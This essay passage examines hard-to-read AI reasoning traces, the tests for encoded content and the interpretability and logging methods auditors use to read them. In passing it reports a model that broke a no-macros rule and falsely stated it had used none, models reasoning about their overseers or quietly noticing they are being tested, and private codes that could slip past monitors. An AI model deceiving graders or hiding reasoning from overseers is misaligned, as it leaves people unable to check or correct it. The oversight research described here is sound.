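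One of the researchers who worked on the o3 samples has since argued that the long repetitions came mostly from safety training near the end of the model's development. Before that stage, o3 repeated itself much less but already used some words with altered meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. The term "watchers" may have arisen because a model that often reasons about its overseers has more use for a short name for them, but this is only a guess.

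### Newer models

The evidence about later OpenAI models is mixed. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more readable than o3. But METR, which evaluates AI models, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that still contain "marinade" and "illusions", words that o3 often used.

Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. OpenAI included this finding in the model's February 2026 system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the model got stuck in repetitive loops. A bilingual auditor could read most of these words, but an English keyword search would miss them.

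Anthropic's models did well in Jose's study, but the company has since reported that a newer model's reasoning is somewhat harder to read. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes the reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. In the strangest cases, the model invented jargon, which Belshaw thought was probably compression. The model usually stopped using this jargon before it addressed a person.

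The same return to clear language appears in Jose's data, probably because developers train answers for people to read, while much of the reasoning goes unread during training. For an auditor, a clear answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was clear, and if a company keeps only the answers, nobody can check the reasoning later.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar change. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports "some increase in illegible thinking relative to other recent models". Most of this text could be at least partly understood. Anthropic describes occasional, highly compressed reasoning that is hard to follow, as in the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview. One example is a set of strangely structured passages about a maths problem that came up in a behavioural test.

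These are the developer's descriptions, with no score to compare with Jose's. They do show that the problem didn't end with o3. But dense text with unfamiliar terms is closer to a specialist's notes than to "disclaim disclaim synergy", and a patient reader can probably understand much more of it.

### Shorthand that saves effort

The most natural explanation for clipped reasoning is compression. Each token costs money and takes time, and some developers reward longer reasoning less. Baker and colleagues quote a coding model that wrote "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A programmer can follow this despite the poor grammar.

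A model is under less pressure than a person to keep such notes readable. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* argues that human languages change slowly because listeners have to understand them. A chain of thought has no audience that must understand it. The directors in the tangram games went back to longer descriptions when they got a new partner, but a model that writes only for itself never gets a new partner, so it has no similar need to return to fuller wording.

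But some of the shorthand doesn't save tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 was trained with a penalty for length, and its reasoning drops verbs and spaces as it goes on. In a puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, one more than the full word. A passage with such abbreviations came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model seems to have imitated the way people abbreviate to save keystrokes.

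Compression also can't explain o3's repetitions, since writing "disclaim" twice takes longer than writing it once. Jose considered a stronger version of this explanation, in which models learn to pack information into a code or to reason in concepts that don't translate into English. Jose thought this unlikely because illegible reasoning was no more successful than legible reasoning, and because Claude models got excellent results while remaining readable.

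### Habits left over from training

Caleb Biddulph, whose post on "vestigial reasoning" Jose draws on, suggests that some of the text is left over from training. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt, including words that didn't contribute to its success. If a few early successes happen to contain "disclaim", the model can learn to keep using it. The word may have been useful earlier in training, or it may never have been useful.

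Removing such a habit can hurt performance even if the habit is useless. Biddulph describes a model that learned to make biased decisions about loan applications. Its score fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. Biddulph thinks the score fell simply because the format was unfamiliar. The drop in Jose's truncation test might have the same cause.

Jose uses the idea more loosely and suggests that the odd words might trigger useful computation without describing it. There is some evidence that only a minority of words matter much in training. In one experiment Jose cites, a model's performance improved when researchers trained it only on the fifth of its tokens where it had been least certain what to write next. Those tokens often marked a move from one line of reasoning to another. Jose suggests that training may strengthen these turning points and neglect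 the text between them.

To separate these possibilities, Biddulph proposes removing the illegible words from successful chains of thought, or replacing them with dots, and then fine-tuning the model on the result. The dots would keep the amount of computation about the same. If the model soon performs as well as before, it didn't need any information in the words; otherwise, it probably did.

### Plain malfunction

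Illegible text can also be a fault that serves no purpose. The Targon results are the clearest example, although that fault came from how the model was run, not how it was trained. Training can also cause such faults if it is unstable or if it rewards correct answers even when the reasoning before them is gibberish.

Jose rejected the strong form of this explanation because QwQ did much worse without its illegible text. That argument is weaker now because the truncation test also removed readable text and might have confused the model. The artefact explanation has a different problem with o3. A fault could explain the loops, but o3 seems to use "watchers" with a fairly stable meaning, which wouldn't be true of meaningless output.

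### Readers who can't follow

Some of the apparent illegibility may come from the model grading the text. In the new run with R1, only three samples scored as high as 5 for illegibility. GPT-4o criticised one of them for chemical structure notation that might confuse readers unfamiliar with it, though a chemist might have given the same text a 2. Jose has since heard that the grader gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Another researcher found that different grading models disagreed, and that they may have penalised Chinese words even where these made sense.

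Readers can easily mistake an error in a model's reasoning for a code. One model wrote the characters 也不知到, which an auditor who doesn't read Chinese might have taken for a secret message. They are meaningless as written, but the last one sounds the same as the last character of 也不知道, "also don't know". People who type Chinese by its pronunciation often make this kind of mistake, and the model presumably learned it from their writing.

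The overhearers in the tangram experiments had similar trouble with sensible names. But this explanation has limits, because according to Jose, the o3 researchers couldn't pick out the meaningful words in many transcripts, even though they had a large collection and knew the model well.

Each of these explanations can be true of different texts, and more than one can be true of the same text. Clipped sentences look like shorthand, R1's nonsense on Targon was mostly malfunction, and o3's reasoning seems to mix words that acquired a meaning with habits that no longer mean anything. An average illegibility score combines all of these, so an auditor can't use it to determine which one they are dealing with.

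### Does training cause drift unless somebody prevents it?

Researchers also disagree about whether drift is the normal result of reinforcement learning. Those who think so cite R1-Zero and o3, and suspect that developers of more readable models did something to keep them readable. Sceptics reply that o3 is an exception, because models from many other companies, some more capable than o3, reason in something close to ordinary English. They also argue that a theory can't be proved wrong if it attributes every readable model to hidden countermeasures.

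The dispute is hard to settle because developers rarely publish what they did to the reasoning text during training. Claude models are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they appear, because Anthropic trained the reasoning of its earlier models directly, and later models learned partly from text that those models wrote. A developer that trains each model on the previous one's reasoning could pass on odd words in the same way, so "marinade" in GPT-5 may not be independent evidence of drift.

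If illegible reasoning has no advantage, developers should be able to train models to write clearly without losing much performance. But training a model to produce reasoning that looks good can also teach it to leave out things that look bad. The resulting chain of thought might be readable but less informative than the messy one it replaced.

### Testing for encoded content

Readable text could in principle also carry a second meaning known only to the model. Anthropic considers this worth testing for before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", among tests of whether the model could evade safeguards. "Extended thinking" is Anthropic's name for a model's written reasoning.

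One way to look for encoded content is to paraphrase the reasoning. A tester collects a model's reasoning on a set of problems, has another model reword it while keeping its plain meaning, and asks the original model to answer from the reworded version. Suppose the original model solves 70 problems out of 100 with its own reasoning, 69 with the paraphrase and 40 with no reasoning. The reasoning helps, but the exact words hardly matter, so little can be hidden in them. If the score with the paraphrase were 45, the original wording would have contributed something that the paraphrase lost.

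The tester would then have to find out what that was. The paraphrase might have left out an ordinary step, or the model might do worse with any text it didn't write itself. Training the model on paraphrased reasoning first reduces the second problem. Jose mentions an earlier experiment of this kind, in which performance fell by only about 3% to 4%. A drop that small means the model could have relied on a hidden code only slightly, if at all, but we can't infer anything from it about models with different training.

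Paraphrasing is harder when the reasoning is illegible, because a paraphraser has to understand a phrase like "disclaim disclaim vantage" before rewording it. If it guesses, it may remove or add meaning. A paraphrase also preserves some features of the original, so a good result doesn't rule out every possible code.

The written reasoning can also be incomplete, even when the result is good. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is often aware that it is being tested but doesn't always put this into words. An auditor could therefore read every word of a chain of thought correctly and still not know that the model was treating the order as a test.

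## Can looking inside a model show what an invented word means to it?

An auditor who can't rely on a model's written reasoning may still be able to examine the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then updates that list using the tokens that came earlier in the text. Researchers call the updated lists activations. Whatever "velm" means to the model has to be somewhere in the activations or in the weights that produce them, but where to look depends on how the model learned the word.

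### Three places where a meaning can be

| How the model learned "velm" | What changed in the model | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A developer added it as a new token and trained it | One new embedding | The vocabulary list, the embedding and the training examples |
| A developer fine-tuned the model on examples that use it | Weights throughout the network | The model before and after, and the training examples |
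| A user defined it in conversation | Nothing | The same model and everything that was in its context window |

A new token is the easiest kind of invented word to detect, because it is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) describes adding such words to Mistral 7B, an open model. Each word had its own 4,096 numbers. Teaching the model the same behaviour with LoRA required training 3,407,872 numbers, none of which belonged to a particular word.

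If a user defines "velm" in conversation, the embeddings of its tokens (perhaps "vel" and "m") stay the same. The meaning appears only in the activations of later layers, so an auditor has to run the whole transcript through the same model again to see it.

A word's meaning can also come from both the prompt and the model's training. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well language models handle new Korean words, reports that a definition in the prompt raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words that appeared after the models' training data ended. For older words, it added only 3.3 points, presumably because the models had already learned many of them. An auditor who finds a definition in the log therefore shouldn't assume it was the model's only source.

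### The case for inventing words on purpose

Some researchers want people to invent more words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people create neologisms, new words for concepts they want to teach a model or learn from it. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word can mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single value in a network that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. It became known as the "sentiment neuron". People can easily assume from that name that the value matches the human idea of sentiment, and they would be more likely to check if it were named with a new word.

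Their best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. A name for such a concept would let players discuss it without a long explanation each time.

One objection is that new words are unnecessary because existing ones can be combined into long descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but reply that it would be like having to describe a house whenever you wanted to mention one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in their title.

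They also tried the idea on Google's Gemma model, where one new word stood for answers that Gemma itself would rate highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma declined to give one. This refusal reflected something about Gemma's standards, because refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. But the difference in scores was modest, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

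### Teaching a frozen model one word

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a way to check what a new word means to the model. They did the following for each of seven concepts, such as short answers or flattery:

1. They froze a small version of Gemma, so that none of its existing numbers could change.
2. They added a new token and gave it the embedding of a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single".
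3. They prepared 2,100 examples. Each had a question ending in "Give me a [new word] answer", a reply that showed the concept and an ordinary reply.
4. They trained only the new embedding, so that the first kind of reply became more likely.
5. They asked Gemma what the word meant, although no example had contained a definition.
6. They put Gemma's description in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

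They scored each word or description by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples:

(result − ordinary result) / (training examples − ordinary result)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short training answers averaged 90. The new word for short answers closed 105% of that gap, bringing the average down to about 55 words.

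Gemma described each word both by listing synonyms and by answering twelve questions about it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the twelve answers into one long description.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
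| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, considering that Gemma had seen only examples. The main exception was the word for using "like" a lot. Its description mentioned "like", but among instructions to sound solitary and slightly awkward. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma had not described the habit, and that Gemini had detected it from how often Gemma's answers used "like".

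A bad description can also get a high score. The word for wrong answers came from examples of incorrect replies, but its description was an instruction to answer with a random word or a string of characters, or to avoid engaging with the question. Such replies are wrong, so the description scored 127%. An auditor could make the same mistake with "velm" by checking only whether the file had left the shared folder, because both "delete this file" and "archive this file" would pass that test.

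### Synonyms that work only for the model

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word for one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look odd or unrelated to people but have the expected effect on a model.

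Gemma's explanation for offering "lack" was that the new token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which is false. A model can therefore supply a glossary entry that works but give a made-up reason for it.

It is harder to tell how much "lack" has to do with brevity. Asking for "a text answer" also shortened replies, to 17.7 sentences, while "a record answer" left them almost unchanged. Because an odd request can itself shorten replies, a fair test would compare "lack" with a range of unrelated words.

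Some of the other synonyms seem to be left over from the neutral word in step 2. The token for using "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The plug-in test showed that the first group were poor synonyms, because they had almost no effect on the use of "like".

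Park and colleagues saw Mistral invent words. They had trained a token called "~kidmode" for answers that suit schoolchildren. When asked to describe such answers, the model sometimes wrote "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained "Poornessily" as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues think these were probably failed attempts to write "~kidmode", which the training replies didn't contain. An auditor who found "Poornessily" in a log might take it for a second code word, so the word would need its own plug-in test.

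### DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary

An earlier claim that a model had a private vocabulary concerned DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which often filled signs and subtitles with gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, typed some of this gibberish back in as a prompt. They took "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" from a generated picture of two farmers talking about vegetables. The first produced images of vegetables and the second produced images of birds. Another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to mean bugs. When they combined the bird and bug phrases with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

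The vocabulary was not very consistent. Daras and Dimakis report that the phrase for bugs produced bugs or pests in only about half the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. The phrase for birds was more reliable but sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style. They found these phrases by trying many strings and keeping the ones that worked, and some strings will look meaningful by luck in such a search.

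Their own explanation doesn't require a hidden language. DALL-E 2 converts every prompt, even a nonsensical one, into a list of numbers and then has to draw something. They suspected that the numbers for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happened to be close to those for "bird". Even ordinary English words didn't have stable meanings in the system. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that it could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture, or apply one word to two different objects. "Hidden vocabulary" was therefore an overstatement for a few strings with partly predictable effects. The security concern was better founded, because a gibberish prompt that works only half the time could still get past a filter that looks for forbidden words.

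### Reading and swapping activations

All the tests so far change the input and watch the output. Researchers can also work on the activations directly, and the simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small formula that predicts some property from an activation. Suppose an auditor reruns 1,000 old sessions and records the activation h at the word "velm". In half of them the assistant archived the file, and in the other half it deleted it. The auditor then fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

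p(archive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

comes out high for the first half and low for the second. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −0.5, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the probability 88%.

If the probe also works on sessions that the auditor kept out of the fitting, the activation contains something that separates the two cases, but it may not be the meaning of "velm". If the assistant mostly deleted old files, the probe might be detecting the file's age. The auditor also has to choose the possible meanings in advance, so a probe for archiving and deleting could not reveal that "velm" meant "hide this from finance". In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues mention probing as an area where researchers tend to find the human-like concepts they hoped for.

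Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The auditor prepares two sessions that are identical except that "velm" is defined as "archive" in the first and "delete" in the second. They copy one layer's activation at "velm" from the second session into the first and let the model continue. If the model deletes the file, that activation carried the meaning. This is the same logic as replacing one agent's message to see whether the other agent reacts.

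In a well-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped part of an activation in this way. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a part of its activations that seemed to represent Texas became active. When the researchers replaced that part with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider this the best available standard for an explanation, because a wrong reading of the activation would probably have failed the test. They also point out that the experiment took a great deal of human work for a single prompt.

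A failed patch is harder to interpret. The new activation at "velm" might have no effect because the assistant uses the earlier definition directly when it chooses an action. The meaning might also be spread over several words or layers.

### Translating activations into English

Natural language autoencoders are meant to save the auditor from having to guess the meaning first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short passages of English. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

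FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a signalling game, with the verbalizer as the sender and the reconstructor as the receiver, and the basic reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Afterwards, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the pair probably wasn't relying much on a hidden code.

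Anthropic used the method in 2026 to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case, Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, although its instructions forbade macros, and added a line to the program stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output never did.

Another case is better corroborated. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply still in the original language.

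Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. Given a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Training made the descriptions more informative but didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Some gains were also small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since developed extensions that reduce false claims, but they also found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

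The choice of layer also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet and found "rabbit" in the description of its plan for the second. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the edited description back into an activation, and patched that into the model. The patch had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 when applied at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A gentler method, which nudged the activation towards the edited version, worked on Opus 4.6 about half the time.

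Šekrst and Geld object to the method at a more basic level. A good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but the description may still not explain what the activation does. For example, "one-word office command, Monday morning, contract open" might be enough to recover the activation at "velm" even though it doesn't mention archiving. They apply the same objection to the experiments with edited descriptions. The model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", which shows that the activation influenced the behaviour but not that it was a belief.

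This objection seems right about any single description. It is weaker when a description leads to a prediction that someone can check independently, as with the faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions in roughly that way, as a source of ideas to confirm by other means. If a description of "velm" mentioned finance, for example, the auditor could test a second meaning that they could not have found from the log alone.

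The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. A suspicious word at least gives the auditor a place to start. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

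### Words that a model is close to saying

A cheaper kind of readout is a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues presented one in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The lens is then

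lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J · h estimates what the activation h contributes to the final layer, and norm rescales that estimate. W is the model's own table for turning final-layer activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote out the count, while the lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method.

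The lens might list "archive" or "delete" at the word "velm". Gurnee and colleagues can also swap the amounts of two such words in an activation without changing the rest. If swapping "archive" and "delete" made the assistant delete the file, the auditor would have causal evidence as well as the list.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's existing vocabulary, so it couldn't list "velm" itself if the model splits the word in two. A concept with no name in that vocabulary could show up only as a scatter of related words, and neologisms are meant to name such concepts. The lens's output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete tool.

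### Do new words help an outsider?

Every neologism also adds a word that outsiders can't read. A developer can call a token "~short", but the model would learn it just as well under the name "velm". Models can also use such words in their own writing. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes training embeddings for a made-up noun and its plural in a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which could then use both forms in its own sentences. If several copies of a model shared such a word, they could use it in messages to each other, and a standard copy of the model wouldn't help outsiders read them.

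A new word's effect may also change with the sentence around it. Hewitt and colleagues trained some words using only the request "Give me a [new word] answer". These words closed 101% of the gap on average with that request, but 75% with other wordings and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training on more varied sentences raised the figure for other wordings to 96% and the figure for combined words to 76%. When Park and colleagues used their two words together, the effect of "~kidmode" fell from 69% of the gap to 23%.

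Many concepts don't need a new word. Park and colleagues' new word "~short" cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, but a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For child-friendly answers, plain English closed 86% of the gap, compared with 69% for the new word. Anyone who reads a log can understand "answer in under 50 words", so replacing it with a private token would make the log harder to audit for almost no benefit.

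Neologisms look more useful for concepts that are hard to describe. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to elicit answers from Gemma to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

Defenders of neologisms can reply that a word made this way comes with examples and a test, unlike a word that grew out of a user's habits. An auditor can read the 2,100 examples, including the replies the model was supposed to avoid when given the word, and repeat the plug-in evaluation. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, leaving the word out restores the original behaviour exactly, so an auditor can compare behaviour with and without the word in a single model. Fine-tuning the whole model doesn't allow this comparison.

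This is a good reply for an auditor who has the examples, the new embedding and the right version of the model. Even then, the examples show only what the developer wanted, and a test can miss a large difference in meaning, as it did with the description that scored 127%. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that new words don't settle whether an explanation reflects what a model is really doing. An auditor who has only the log has neither the examples nor the test, and would have been better off if the user had typed an ordinary word such as "short".

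## How can a private vocabulary be made open to audit, and at what cost?

An auditor who has only the log can't recover a definition that nobody saved, so the company has to save the evidence when the user gives the order. If it does, users can keep most of their private words. The hard part is deciding how much to save and how much to inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong.

### One command with its full record

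Suppose the user, a sales manager, types "velm" on 12 March with a contract open, and the company's software saves this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact command | "velm", typed by the sales manager at 16:42 with the Hartley contract open |
| Definition in force | Note saved on 3 February: "velm = archive the open file" |
| Other memory in force | Note saved on 9 March: "Hartley files go in the restricted archive" |
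| Model version | The exact version, with the company's standing instructions |
| Interpretation, written before acting | "Move the contract to the restricted archive" |
| Action, from the file server | Contract moved at 16:42; finance can no longer open it |

With this record, the auditor can explain the missing contract in a few minutes. The user told the assistant to archive the file, a note from three days earlier had changed the destination, and the assistant followed both notes. If company rules let sales managers archive their own files but let only the legal department restrict access, the user exceeded their authority with the note of 9 March, which doesn't contain the word "velm".

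Without the two notes, the auditor knows only that the user typed "velm" and that the contract went somewhere finance can't open it. If "velm" means "hide this from finance", the fault lies with the user. If it means "archive this", the fault lies with the assistant for picking the wrong folder, or with the company if its own instructions send every contract there. The interpretation line doesn't help much, because it gives the assistant's reading of the order but not the reason for it. Asking the model for the reason later is risky, since models sometimes make reasons up, as Gemma did when it explained "lack" as Ancient Greek.

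Saving the notes and instructions with every command would take little storage. If they come to 2,000 words, or about 12 kilobytes, copying them into the records of 10,000 commands would take 120 megabytes. The software could also save each version of the notes once and put only the version number in each record.

The record must also be protected from changes by the user and the assistant. One common method is to calculate a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later alters the note of 3 February, every later fingerprint stops matching, and an outsider who kept a recent one can prove the change. This method detects only later changes, not entries that were false when the software wrote them.

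Current logs tend to leave out much of this. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, they usually hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who had authority or whether the two sides understood each other. It proposes also recording changes of authority, points where a person was supposed to check the system, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, who made the final decision, and signs that the two sides understood each other. A dated definition of "velm" would be a good example of such a sign.

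### Definitions that end in fixed commands

In Voxelurn, a reader could trace every new phrase back to core commands that users couldn't redefine. Developers can give an office assistant a similar core if they put it outside the language model. The assistant can then change files only by calling a few fixed functions, such as move(file, folder), delete(file) and set_access(file, group), and the software logs each call. If the user has quietly told the assistant that "archive" now means "delete", the log will still show a delete.

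Agents already work much like this when they operate other software. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026) describes how an agent turns an ordinary request into a structured message with predefined fields, which another program then acts on. Freestone warns that the user's intention may get lost in the conversion. A log of function calls has the same weakness because it records exactly what the assistant did without recording what the user wanted.

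Fixed functions can also have effects that don't appear in the call. In the Hartley case, the assistant called only move(contract, restricted archive). Finance lost access because of that folder's settings, which an administrator may have chosen years before. An auditor needs to know what the folder's permissions were on 12 March as well as what the call was. If the user types "tidy this up" and the assistant makes forty calls, the auditor can check each call without learning why the assistant made it.

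### Saying the order back

A user can catch a wrong interpretation if the assistant restates the order before acting on it. Freestone distinguishes readback, in which the receiver repeats the message, from back briefing, in which the receiver puts the sender's intention in other words. Readback is useless for a private word, since the assistant would only repeat "velm". A back brief would be something like "I'll move the Hartley contract to the restricted archive, where finance can't open it. Go ahead?"

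An honest user who hadn't thought about finance can now stop the order, while a dishonest user has to approve in plain English what they had hoped to order in code. A supervisor who searches the log for "finance" will find that approval, even without knowing that "velm" exists.

Aviation has long relied on readback, in which a pilot repeats a controller's clearance and the controller listens for mistakes. The procedure can fail, as it did in the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in March 1977 and 583 people died. The KLM co-pilot had read back the clearance for the route to be flown after take-off, then added words that the Spanish investigators transcribed as "we are now at take-off". The controller seems to have thought the aircraft was waiting on the runway, when it was already accelerating. He answered "OK" and told the crew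 to stand by, but another radio call at the same moment garbled most of his reply.

The co-pilot had repeated the route clearance correctly. The fatal misunderstanding was about permission to take off, which the controller had never given, so nobody had to read it back. The accident shows that a correct readback of one instruction can hide a disagreement about another. An assistant that restates "archive the contract" without mentioning the loss of access would fail in a similar way. One accident can't show how many errors readback prevents, though, and pilots and controllers still use it every day.

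Freestone points out that having an agent restate its orders (back briefing) also can't ensure that it will do what it said, or do anything at all, so the auditor still needs the file server's own record. He nonetheless recommends back briefing as a minimum safeguard, and suggests that users who keep getting clarifying questions will learn to give more precise orders.

### A smaller set of words

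After the Tenerife runway collision, aviation authorities reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off, and controllers and pilots now say "departure" in all other cases. A company could go further and have its assistant accept only commands from a short approved list.

People may mind a restricted vocabulary less than one would expect. In *Do We Need Natural Language?*, Mu and Sarkar (2019) had 16 graduate students and recent graduates each play 27 levels of SHRDLURN, the block game in which a computer learns a player's language from scratch. Half could type anything, while the game accepted only eleven words from the other half, including "add", "remove", "leftmost" and four colours.

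| Measure | Eleven words | Any words |
|---|---|---|
| Places scrolled to find the right arrangement | 7.63 | 12.9 |
| Words per command | 3.36 | 5.12 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 48.8 | 72.5 |
| Players' rating of their own success, out of 100 | 66.9 | 39.4 |
| Frustration, out of 100 | 49.4 | 52.5 |

Mu and Sarkar summarise this as the same or better performance. The difference in scrolling looks large but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), which is unsurprising with eight people in each group. The differences in effort and perceived success were significant. Restricted players also seemed to find the game less mentally demanding, though this result fell just short of significance. Frustration differed little between the groups.

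The best player who could choose words freely typed orderly commands like "remove last red block" and averaged 4.08 places, better than the average restricted player. The worst player with the same freedom typed things like "move nothing" and averaged 28.9. Restricting word choice may therefore mostly help people who wouldn't find a consistent style by themselves.

The game was close to ideal because the eleven words matched the computer's possible actions almost exactly. Mu and Sarkar limit their conclusion to tasks with a definite set of actions, and consider it more relevant to typing than to speech. They also didn't test whether an outsider could understand the commands. Even in the restricted version, the computer began without knowing what any of the words meant, so a player could in principle have taught it that "red" means brown. To help an auditor, a company therefore has to fix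 the meanings of the words as well as the list, because an office assistant that accepts only "archive", "copy" and "send" could still learn from its user that "copy" means "delete".

### The case for unambiguous orders

Freestone makes a more general case against commanding machines in ordinary language. His occasional paper from the Australian Army Research Centre doesn't necessarily represent Army policy. He defines a command broadly, as a way to control another's behaviour without direct force. He argues that human language is full of ambiguity and depends heavily on shared context because it evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals. Programming languages avoid both problems because their designers built them to give orders to a machine that has no interests of its own.

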